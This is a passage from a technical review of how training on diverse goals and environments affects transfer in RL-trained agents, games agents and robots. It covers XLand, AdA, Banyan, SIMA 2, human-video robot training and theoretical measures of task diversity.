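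*EnvHarness* (2026) makes a related comparison without changing a model's weights. Agents that repair software collected written skills from training environments and looked them up later. Environments designed around an agent's weaknesses produced more useful skills than the same number of unmodified or automatically generated environments. This supports choosing environments carefully, although reinforcement learning may not follow the same pattern as looking up written skills.

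### Tasks that a model could not learn alone

Training on a mixture of tasks can teach a model a task that it can't learn by practising it alone. Li and colleagues found three examples: a task about word order, a word puzzle, and translating statements into logical formulas. Their 7-billion-parameter model made no progress when it trained on any one of these by itself. When it trained on a mixture of 512 tasks, its performance on all three rose sharply after about 300 steps, which they call an "Emergent Moment".

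If tasks in the mixture came up equally often, the model had trained on only about 75 problems per task by then. More practice at the three tasks can't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues think the model carried over ways of reasoning from other tasks, but they did not test this.

Partial success on easier, related tasks is one possible mechanism. The algorithm makes eight attempts at each problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of problems produce even one success. If practice on related tasks raises the rate to 5%, about 34% of problems produce at least one, and the model can start learning from the task directly. The improvement could look sudden even if the underlying skill had been growing for hundreds of steps. The robot-sorting puzzles followed a similar pattern.

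To test part of this explanation, Sancaktar and colleagues created 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings. The medium problem is to find the smallest sector that contains a list of bearings, and the hard problem is to do this for every point in a network. For comparison, they used unrelated problems of the same three difficulties.

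The chains helped models solve more of the medium and hard problems during training. Gains on outside tests were modest and came mainly when training moved abruptly from one difficulty level to the next. Easier related problems can therefore help a model learn a hard task without improving its broader abilities much.

Training on a varied mixture may also help by keeping the model trying different approaches, since training on a single task can make it repeat the same kind of answer. Other tasks may teach it to check its work or follow the required answer format. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing related tasks from the mixture or replacing them with unrelated ones of similar difficulty.

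The three abilities appeared suddenly, but they seem to have been targeted, since the reward scheme covered these tasks. CUA-Gym provides a better example of an untargeted ability. During reinforcement learning, a model began to combine several actions in one turn, such as opening a menu, choosing "Export" and selecting a file type. It went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and needed 33–45% fewer turns to do equally well.

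Wang and colleagues did not directly reward the model for combining actions. They explain that each task had a limited number of turns, so attempts that used fewer turns were more likely to finish and earn a reward. The model mostly combined actions whose results were predictable and avoided doing so when it needed to see what happened next. The same limit applied across many applications, so the model could practise this skill on any task. But a single long task with a tight limit might have taught it the same skill.

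### More transfer from the same tasks

Researchers can also improve transfer without adding environments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model makes several independent attempts at a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which trains a model to learn from one attempt to the next. The model has up to three attempts, and after each failure it writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next.

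Success on a later attempt also earns credit for the earlier ones. With the standard setting, each additional attempt multiplies this credit by 0.6. If a model fails once and then earns a reward of 1, its first attempt receives 0.6. If it succeeds only on the third attempt, the first receives 0.36. Ordinary training would give a failed first attempt no credit, even if it revealed where an important object was.

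Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four types of task in a text-based household: moving an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it and heating it. They then tested the model on two types of task they kept out of training.

| Held-out task | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
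| Find two objects and put them away | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer and ordinary training used the same types of training task and the same number of attempts, though LaMer took about twice as long. The extra transfer therefore can't come from greater goal diversity. It may have come partly from learning how to respond to failure. In a simulated online shop, LaMer succeeded less often than ordinary training on the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) but more often after three attempts (89.1% against 75.2%).

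The held-out household tasks were also close to the training tasks, since cooling an object involves mostly the same steps as heating one. Reinforcement learning can make a model perform worse in an entirely different environment.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in others. Training in a household simulator raised success there by 47.2 points, but success in an online shop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. They then repeated the training with small amounts of irrelevant text in half of the attempts, such as a description of a shopping page on a monitor in the house. Success in the shop then fell only to 23.8%, so the irrelevant text prevented almost half of the loss without adding any new goals.

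Similarity between environments didn't fully predict which skills would survive. In another experiment, the model started with an 18.0% success rate in a simulated science laboratory. Its success rate in the laboratory fell to 10.0% after training in the household environment, which involves similar actions, but only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

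Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves more of a model's general ability when the model must pick out useful information from a detailed description and plan many steps ahead. They call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because they compared only four environments. Their results still give developers a reason to consider what each new environment requires a model to do, even when its subject looks unfamiliar.

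## How far skills transfer from generated worlds

It is hard to know how far a skill transfers when training may have included tasks similar to the test tasks. When researchers generate simulated worlds themselves, they know what each task consists of, so they can keep chosen tasks out of training and describe exactly how those differ from the training tasks.

### A language for goals

The best-known early attempt is XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how software assembled XLand's landscapes and goals. Each landscape has floors and ramps at different heights, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can move. Even a nine-by-nine-tile area allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Up to three players share a landscape, each with a gadget that either freezes an object for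 five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting point.

Goals are built from simple conditions, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing another player. Several conditions together form an option, and a goal can offer up to three options. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when condition $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s).$$

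A player earns a reward of 1 whenever all the conditions in at least one of the goal's options are true. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. About 200 possible conditions combine into more than $10^{18}$ goals. Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player. The seeker has to see the opponent, and the hider has to stay out of sight.

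Most random combinations are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system ran each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions. It used the task for training only if random actions scored poorly and the agent reliably beat them but rarely scored highly. The thresholds for these conditions changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, and the system replaced weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering the copies' thresholds. Later agents faced stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed that progression.

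After five generations of training, the best agent earned at least some reward on 95% of held-out tasks, including every one that people could solve. Stooke and colleagues also compared its scores with the best that a reference group of trained agents could achieve. Its median score was 112% of that level, and 90% of its scores were above 82%. When they stopped filtering the tasks in a similar experiment, the tenth-percentile score fell by about 65%. An enormous range of goals was therefore not enough without a way to pick useful ones, which fits the later results with adaptive difficulty in language models.

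### Hide-and-seek without practice

Stooke and colleagues designed 42 further tasks by hand and kept them out of training. They report that the agent did well at hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag, though none of these were among the roughly 700,000 games it had trained on. In capture the flag, it could find the opponent's flag and carry it back to its own base. By contrast, the hide-and-seek agents that Baker and colleagues trained in 2019 had played only hide-and-seek.

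The XLand agent also developed general habits. If it didn't know how to reach a goal, it experimented until it recognised that it had succeeded. It used objects as simple tools, and it tagged players who were holding something relevant to its goal, whatever those players were trying to do.

Training supported experimentation and tool use without directly rewarding either. The agent never saw its reward, so it had to recognise success by itself. Training targeted this skill, though not experimentation, through a separate objective that taught the agent's network to predict which of the goal's conditions were true. Tool use could earn reward indirectly, because the target sometimes lay on a higher floor and moving another object could be the best way to reach it.

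### Learning the rules within minutes

In XLand, objects behaved in much the same way in every task. Two years later, another DeepMind team added rules that differ from task to task and are often hidden. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to discover these rules. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might produce a purple cube in one task and make both objects disappear in another.

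AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from what it remembers, much as a language model can learn from examples in its prompt. In one task where the wrong pair of objects vanishes, AdA tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated that one more efficiently. By the eighth attempt, it scored nearly as well as a copy that had trained on held-out tasks like this one.

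Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, and extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its median score improved about as quickly as human players' did, though the players complained of lag.

AdA's training targeted adaptation, since AdA always trained on series of one to six attempts. Its use of demonstrations is a better example of an untargeted ability. Bauer and colleagues let an expert agent control AdA's character during the first attempt and then handed control back. Although nothing like this had happened in training, AdA did better on later attempts than it did without a demonstration, but not as well as the expert.

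They also compared two pools of training tasks:

| | Worlds | Games | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large pool | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that a large network can overfit even to the 200 million tasks in the smaller pool. The larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Both pools also came from one generator, so the comparison tests the number of tasks more than their variety. In a separate comparison between two pools of equal size, a larger network helped less when the tasks were simple.

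### Separating three kinds of variety

Banyan, the small grid world where an agent makes objects from recipes, allows a cleaner test. Seth and colleagues varied floor plans, objects and recipe shapes one at a time. The agent first trained on a collection of tasks with 1 to 10,000 floor plans or sets of objects, or 1 to 256 recipe shapes. This training lasted 100 million steps regardless of the collection's size. The agent then moved to a new collection of held-out tasks.

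More variety of any kind in training shrank the transfer gap, which is the change in success when the agent switches to the new collection. This held for two quite different learning algorithms. One of them learns to predict future reward and uses its predictions to choose actions. After more varied training, its predictions were more accurate from the start of the new collection, so the agent seems to have learned features of the tasks that carried over.

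An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly. If it succeeds 30% of the time on both collections, its gap is zero. In Banyan, though, agents with more varied training also began the new collection at a higher level.

Seth and colleagues repeated the test in a world with continuous movement, where the agent steers a point around a plane and carries objects to a station that combines them. Increasing the number of recipes in the first collection from 1 to 1,000 narrowed the gap from about −0.95 to −0.5. This was a large improvement, but an agent that knew 1,000 recipes still lost about 50 percentage points of success when the recipes changed.

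In the grid world, only variety in recipe shapes improved later performance on the old collection. In the continuous world, variety in objects also helped, by preventing forgetting, so the special importance of recipe shapes may be specific to the grid world.

### When variety slows later learning

Seth and colleagues let agents keep learning through ten collections in a row, with 100 million steps on each, whereas most studies of transfer stop training before they test the agent. They increased the number of floor plans and recipe shapes together, so 16 of each gave 256 combinations and 256 of each gave 65,536.

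| Floor plans and recipe shapes per collection | Success at the end of the tenth collection |
|---|---|
| 16 of each | 94% |
| 32 of each | 89% |
| 64 of each | 87% |
| 128 of each | 83% |
| 256 of each | 81% |

The agents with the most variety started well but hardly improved, finishing the third collection at 79% and the tenth at 81%. Agents with 16 of each finished the first collection at only 69%, but they got better at learning new collections.

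Seth and colleagues tried replacing parts of the network that had little effect on its output, sending agents back to earlier collections for 20% more training, and giving each collection its own output layer. None of these remedies restored steady improvement at the highest level of variety. With separate output layers, success fell to about 10% each time agents switched collections, and variety no longer improved performance on the first collection. Networks of 16 different sizes and one with a different kind of memory all showed the same slowdown. All these tests used the same basic learning algorithm, and Seth and colleagues did not combine the remedies.

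The pattern also appeared in Kinetix, the physics game with only one goal. With moderate variety, agents kept getting better at new collections of scenes but forgot the first. With 65,536 scenes per collection, they stopped getting better at new collections, but they ended with a higher success rate on the first than when they had moved on from it. Success rates were lower throughout than in Banyan.

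In this pattern, the old skill improves while new learning stalls, unlike in ordinary interference. Seth and colleagues think training keeps refining what the collections share.

A simpler explanation, lack of practice, doesn't fit all the results. Training time was fixed, so with 65,536 combinations, each got 1/256 as much practice as it would have with 256. But by the end, the agents with the most variety did better on the first collection than on the tenth, which they had just practised. Both collections had received the same amount of training, so order seems to matter.

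Seth and colleagues propose that the agents suffer from a form of primacy bias, a tendency for a network to keep relying on the features it learned first. They did not test this, but the DeepMind projects offer some indirect support. Bauer and colleagues found that a fresh network that began by imitating an older one did better than the older one after the same total amount of experience. They suspected that a network can learn poor features early on and that imitation helps it avoid them. In XLand, the fifth generation of agents, which also began by imitating its predecessor, overtook the fourth even when the fourth kept training for just as long. Restarting with a fresh network might therefore help in Banyan too, but Seth and colleagues did not try it.

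The slowdown may matter little to developers who stop training a system before they release it. It matters more to anyone hoping that broad training will produce agents that keep learning. A broadly trained agent could start every new set of tasks at a respectable level and still be worse at mastering them than an agent trained more narrowly.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Held-out tasks in a generated world usually consist of the same parts as the training tasks. If every goal combined three of XLand's 200 or so conditions, there would be about 1.3 million possible goals. An agent trained on a random 1% of them would practise each condition in nearly 200 goals and would encounter about 86% of all pairs of conditions at least once. It could then do well on most of the remaining 99% without meeting an unfamiliar condition.

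Success on these tasks is still an achievement, because an agent can't memorise $10^{18}$ goals and must have learned to respond to the parts of a goal and combine what it knows about them. Stooke and colleagues also excluded tasks too similar to the test set, not just exact copies. But hide-and-seek and capture the flag used the same conditions, objects and controls as the training games. The results are strong evidence that skills transfer to new combinations, but much weaker evidence that they transfer to new kinds of problem.

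AdA had trouble when a task required something rare in its training. For example, it could not solve a hand-designed task that human players could, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. This situation hardly ever arises in XLand. Bauer and colleagues also found that human demonstrations sometimes helped AdA a great deal but could not make up for the limits of its training tasks.

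The ten-collection experiment in Banyan goes somewhat further, because no merge from one collection appeared in another. Agents with varied training performed about as well at the start of each new collection as at the end of the last, so they must have learned an approach that didn't depend on knowing each merge. The environment made this easier by placing only the recipe's own ingredients on the grid. An agent could make progress by trying pairs of the items it found there, although about half of the wrong pairs would end the attempt.

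Most of these results can fairly be called interpolation, if the term includes new arrangements of familiar parts. All of them are consistent with the view that models gain mainly what they practised, provided that working with the parts counts as practice. Those who believe in broad training can reply that people also solve most new problems by recombining what they know. To show more general competence, an agent would have to succeed with new parts, such as an unfamiliar gadget or a condition that no training goal included.

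### Games that other people designed

Commercial video games provide some of that novelty, because their designers weren't trying to match anyone's training tasks. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) trained an agent in seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing, and it then practised with reinforcement learning.

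The team tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with 2 for its predecessor, SIMA 1. In The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction device, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It worked out how to use the device partly by reading on-screen prompts.

This is transfer to new parts, but training on many games doesn't fully explain it. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model, which had already learned a lot about Minecraft and could read the screen. SIMA 1 trained on a similar range of games without Gemini and mostly failed in unfamiliar ones. Without game training, two versions of Gemini also did badly, succeeding at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. SIMA 2 seems to have needed both broad pretraining and practice taking actions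 in games. The team did not vary the number of games, so we can't tell whether ten worked better than two or three would have.

Game training also weakened some of the model's other skills. SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The team describes these losses as modest.

Other projects have trained on far more games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a 40% success rate, for example, to about 61%. But the models trained from scratch had no earlier training at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of games and how much from the amount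 of video.

Training on a few games can also produce some transfer. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment with browser games in which a four-billion-parameter model learned from programs that followed fixed rules to play two or three games. On the first task in each of two new games, the model succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the best alternatives managed 19 and 12. The survey also warns against confusing a network that plays many games it trained on with one that can play a game it has never seen.

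The SIMA Team has also begun to train agents in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates realistic scenes from a description and updates them as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes while Gemini scored its attempts. It then did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Genie 3 isn't limited to a fixed list of tiles and objects, as XLand is, so it could supply much more varied training. So far, most of the tasks have only required the agent to find something, such as a red mushroom, and go to it. An agent can learn to do that in places that look very different without learning any new rules.

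## Robots that learn from human video after broad training

Physical robots are slower and more expensive to train than agents in games, because a person usually has to steer the robot through every example. Video of people doing the same jobs is cheaper to collect, but a human arm looks and moves differently from a robot's, and robots have had trouble learning from such video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether broad training on robot data makes human video more useful. Nobody had designed that training for this purpose, so any benefit would be an unusual kind of untargeted ability, the ability to learn from a new source.

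### Treating a person as another robot

The researchers, from Georgia Tech and the company Physical Intelligence, used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. Such a model first trains on images and text, then learns to imitate recordings of people operating robots.

People recorded the human data by wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated household tasks. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the hand's motion into the format used for a robot's gripper. Written labels described each step. The video did not show when a gripper should open or close, so the model had to learn that from robot data. Otherwise the researchers treated a person as one more type of robot, with no special method for matching hands to grippers.

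The researchers collected only 14 hours of human video for four tasks. They then trained π0.5 further on equal parts of this video and robot data from the most similar task robots had already practised. Each test included something shown only in the video.

| Task | What only the video showed | Scoring | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | Success if all three bottles are on the rack | 32% | 71% |
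| Dresser | An unfamiliar bedroom | Success if a necklace and a hair clip are both in the right containers | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | Share of nine items put in the right place | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | Sorting accuracy with six white and six brown eggs | 57% | 78% |

In the egg task, robots had practised packing eggs into cartons but never sorting them by colour. They ignored colour when trained without the human video, and adding it led them to put an average of four more eggs in the right carton.

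Kareer and colleagues ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, which is few for a task that a robot either completes or fails. With 20 trials each, the dresser result would be 5 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spice rack result is much harder to explain by chance.

The robot learned from the human video both what to do next and how to move. For the spice rack and the dresser, the model writes the next step, then carries it out. When only the step-writing part had learned from human video, the robot followed its own instructions incorrectly, for example by picking up a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the movement part had learned from it, the model kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so.

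Human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks. It was clearly less useful for clearing the table, but so were 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm. Learning from a human hand may therefore be no harder for the model than learning from an unfamiliar robot.

### When the video began to help

To find out whether broad pretraining mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with six versions of the model. The first had no robot pretraining. The next four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available scene and task combinations for the two types of robot used in the tests. The last had also trained on data from many other types of robot. The researchers trained one copy of each version on robot data alone and another on robot data plus human video, then measured the difference in score.

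The video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%. It helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and still more after training on other robots. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), a post about the study, compares this to abilities that appear in language models only above a certain scale. But six starting points are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and the gains didn't all begin at the same stage. On the dresser task, the video gave no benefit up to 50% and may have done harm.

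Robots trained only on robot data also got steadily better at the spice rack and at clearing the table as pretraining broadened. But their egg sorting soon stopped improving, while robots also trained on human video kept getting better at it. Broader pretraining made the robots much better at learning to sort eggs by colour from video of people, though pretraining on its own did not teach them this.

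This result partly supports two of the rival views. Those who believe in broad training can point out that the same 14 hours of video were useless to a narrowly trained robot. But the broadly trained robot learned to sort eggs only from examples of egg sorting, which fits the view that models gain mainly what they were trained on.

Kareer and colleagues think that broad pretraining leads the model to represent a task similarly whether a human or a robot performs it, much as Caruana's steering network used the same features for several labels. They plotted the model's internal representations with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. Without robot pretraining, human and robot data formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became broader, although every model received the same later training. But a t-SNE map can distort distances, and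 the overlap may have accompanied better transfer without causing it.

### More hours or more variety

The broader datasets were also larger. A model trained on a quarter of the combinations of scene and task presumably had far fewer hours of training data than one trained on all of them, and adding other robots added more data. Kareer and colleagues write that transfer grows with the "size and diversity" of pretraining. To separate the two, they would have had to vary the range of scenes and tasks while keeping the number of hours fixed.

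Such experiments remain rare in robotics, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). One of the clearest comes from *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which describes pretraining on up to 5,000 hours of first-person video. The researchers built two series of datasets. In one, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, so adding hours only added repetition. In the other, the 100-hour set covered 62 tasks and 222 scenes, and larger sets added new ones.

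Performance on later robot tasks rose faster when variety and hours grew together than when only hours grew. If both series ended with the same 5,000 hours, the faster-rising one must have started lower, so 100 hours of narrow video would have been worse than 100 hours of varied video. The study by Kareer and colleagues lacks this comparison. *Ego4WAM* (2026) also supports the conclusion that the usefulness of a collection of human video depends on more than its total hours.

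The kind of variety matters too. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) compared pretraining sets that differed in their variety of scenes and skills. Both kinds helped about equally in familiar conditions, but variety in scenes helped more when the objects and surroundings changed. *EgoVerse* (2026) used a fixed two hours of video, recorded by between 1 and 16 people, and tested predictions on a 17th. Together with similar tests across scenes, the results suggest that variety in people and variety in places help in different ways, and that which matters more depends on the task.

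Other results show that variety can fail to help, or can even do harm. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), simulated robots learned from 50,000 demonstrations how to pick up objects. Spreading the demonstrations over more environments made little difference, but adding more demonstrations in the same 5,000 environments did help. The researchers suspect that picking depends on the objects' shapes and not on the scenery. Each environment also had several rooms, so even a small set of environments may have been varied enough.

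*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on standard public robot data succeeded at 77.3% of simulated tasks. Adding recordings from other real robots lowered this to 73.8%, and adding simulated recordings lowered it further to 72.1%. The researchers attribute the declines to interference between datasets with different structures. Kareer and colleagues found that adding data from other robots improved results, so the benefit must depend on which data developers add and how they combine it.

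*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another survey, reports that π0.5's developers removed parts of its training data to see what each contributed. Data from other robots and environments was important for working in unfamiliar homes. Images and text from the web mainly helped with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. This supports the idea that varied robot experience matters, but removing a source also makes the dataset smaller.

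### Is broad robot training necessary?

Several teams tested human video again in the autumn of 2026, mostly with more of it. In *UniWAM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a world-action model, which predicts both what the cameras will see next and how the robot should move. They used 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without a similar amount of human video. They found a similar change from harm to benefit, with human video lowering performance when there was little data but raising it from 1,000 hours upwards. With the full datasets, human video increased success on 50 simulated tasks in altered scenes from 62.8% to 67.6%.

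Chen and colleagues credit the amount of data. They fitted the model's prediction error to the formula

$$L(D)\approx0.03205-0.00302\ln D,$$

where $D$ is the total number of hours of human and robot data. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would give an error of zero at about 41,000 hours. Chen and colleagues did not vary the range of tasks separately from the hours, so they may have observed the same effect as Kareer and colleagues and given it a different explanation.

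They also trained the model to describe human and robot movements in the same words. With these descriptions, its representations of human and robot data overlapped much more. Language labels might therefore cause some of the effect that Kareer and colleagues attribute to breadth. However, all the models in the earlier study had labelled steps in their final training, including those that gained nothing from the video, so the labels alone were not enough there. Broader pretraining may still have supplied more of them.

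*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of human video by holding the robot data fixed at about 350 hours while increasing the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of roughly 1,850 hours. The study tested both a vision-language-action model and a world-action model. Errors in predicting how a robot's wrist would move from place to place fell by 10–20%. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions did not consistently improve, perhaps because those are harder to measure from video and differ more between people and robots.

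Both models then practised on simulated kitchen tasks. Over 240 trials each, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. These gains are 13 and 14 extra successes, respectively, and either could be chance on its own.

Yuan and colleagues also found that detailed captions worked better than captions of just a verb and a noun. Training on human video from one source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the error of training on a mixture of sources with a similar number of hours. This strongly suggests that diversity helps, though it may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers acknowledge that robot supervision also differed between the two conditions.

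The results also suggest that overlap between the representations of human and robot data may help some systems learn from people but doesn't seem necessary. As the amount of human video increased, the two sets of representations moved closer together inside the vision-language-action model but not consistently inside the world-action model, yet both models became better at predicting wrist movement.

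Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that broad robot pretraining is not always necessary. In *EWAM*, they pretrained a model on about 2,084 hours of human video, trained it on 50 simulated tasks with four types of robot, and tested it on a fifth type. Its best success rate was 66.9%, compared with 40.1% for the same model without the human video. Neither version had robot pretraining before training on these tasks, though training on 50 tasks with four types of robot is already fairly varied.

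A second experiment used much narrower robot data. A real humanoid robot learned a pouring task from 60 robot demonstrations, but succeeded in only one of ten trials after the researchers changed the tablecloth and cups. Adding up to 1,000 human demonstrations raised this to six of ten, without any of the team's own human or robot pretraining. Adding 30 human demonstrations gave two successes, the same as adding 30 more robot demonstrations. With ten trials per setting, only the largest of these differences is meaningful.

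The video may have helped so early because of how it was prepared. Wang, Wen and colleagues measured wrist motion with trackers, worked out when a gripper should close, and calculated arm movements that the robot could perform. Kareer and colleagues deliberately left out most of this work. Broad pretraining and careful data conversion may therefore be two ways to bridge the difference between people and robots.

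### Combining navigation tasks

Training on several tasks can also let a robot combine them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VLingNav*, trained one model on three navigation tasks: finding an object from a written description, finding something shown in a picture, and following a person described in words. They used it to control a four-legged robot in homes, offices and outdoors, with no further training on real-world data.

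The robot could search for a target and then follow it, although no training task combined the two. It could also follow a target shown in a picture, even though every tracking instruction in training was written, and it followed moving things other than people. Training did not target these abilities, but they consist of familiar parts, like the new combinations of goals in XLand.

Wang and colleagues show the combinations only in example runs and give no success rate for them. They measured success at the separate tasks on the real robot with ten trials for each target or tracking scenario. In simulation, the joint model beat models trained on a single task, even at that task. The joint model presumably had more training data in total, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between small and large robot datasets.

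General video training also helped. When the researchers left 1.6 million ordinary video question-and-answer examples out of training, success at finding unfamiliar kinds of object in simulation fell from 50.1% to 43.1%. They did not compare the joint model with a search model that hands over to a separate tracking model. Such a system could perform the same sequence, but its designers would have to decide in advance when to switch.

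## Whether goal diversity predicts which abilities appear and when

A developer about to train a system on a thousand goals might want to forecast its average score on held-out tasks, which abilities it will gain, and when each will appear during training. One of these forecasts can succeed while the others fail. For example, if the average over 100 held-out tasks rises from 40% to 50%, ten tasks may have gone from complete failure to complete success, or all 100 may have improved a little. The steady rises in InternBootcamp and RLVE would fit either pattern.

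### Why counting goals is not enough

Counting goals gives each one the same weight, even if it nearly duplicates another. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, instead measure how well the training tasks cover the features they share. In their model, a shared representation $h$ turns the raw input into a few features, and a simpler function $f$, different for each task, turns those features into an answer.

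In the simplest version, $f$ is just a list of weights on the features. With two features, each task is then an arrow on a flat page. If the matrix $A$ has one row for each of $t$ tasks, the diversity $\nu$ is the smallest singular value of $A^{\top}A/t$, which measures how much the tasks use whichever direction they use least. For ten parallel arrows of length 1, all pointing along the first feature, the matrix is

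$$\frac{A^{\top}A}{10}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nu=0.$$

For just two arrows at right angles, it is

$$\frac{A^{\top}A}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nu=0.5,$$

which is the highest value possible with two features and arrows of length 1. Adding eight more copies of the first arrow to this pair lowers the diversity to 0.1, because only one task in ten now uses the second feature.

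Tripuraneni and colleagues then prove a limit on how much worse the system will do on a new task than the best possible predictor. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per training task, $m$ is the number of examples of the new task, and $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure the complexity of the shared representation and of the task-specific functions. The first term is the error from learning the shared features, divided by the diversity. The second is the error from learning the new task's own weights. If diversity falls to a fifth, the developer needs 25 times as many examples per training task for the same guarantee, and if it falls to zero, no number of examples can provide that guarantee.

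The proof assumes that one representation suits all the tasks, including the new one, and that all tasks have the same mix of inputs. It also assumes that the system can represent the correct solution and finds the best fit to its training data. The guarantee doesn't cover an ability that depends on a feature no training task uses. It also doesn't cover zero-shot transfer, because the system needs examples of the new task.

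The formula gives an upper limit on the error but doesn't predict its actual value, and it has no term for when an ability appears during training. To calculate $\nu$, a developer would have to know which features the tasks use. Researchers can know this in an artificial problem, but nobody has a list of those features for a language model.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the number of training tasks and their spread independently. Networks trained on few tasks did badly on all new ones. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range of directions did well on new tasks within that range but badly outside it. Networks did well outside their training range only when the spread of the training tasks, measured as an angle, reached about 120°. Problems with more dimensions required more tasks, but the angle stayed about the same. Forecasting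 which new tasks a system can handle would therefore require knowing both the number of training tasks and their spread.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In an influential early experiment, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tried to find how many tasks in-context learning requires. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt.

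Each task resembles a hidden price list for eight goods. The prompt contains up to 16 shopping baskets with their total bills, which include small random errors, and the network has to predict the bill for the next basket. Training uses a fixed number of price lists, but the baskets are always new.

The network could memorise the price lists and find the ones that best fit the bills in the prompt. This is the best strategy for the training tasks, but it does badly on new lists. The network could instead use ridge regression, a standard method that works out the prices from the bills and so can handle any list. Training never required the network to handle new lists, so this general method is a modest example of an untargeted ability.

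The networks behaved as if they had memorised the price lists when there were up to about 64 of them, and got gradually better at new lists as the number grew beyond that. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training without adding lists. The effect depended on whether the number of lists was above or below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Extra training made the network behave more like a memoriser below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have reduced the training error further.

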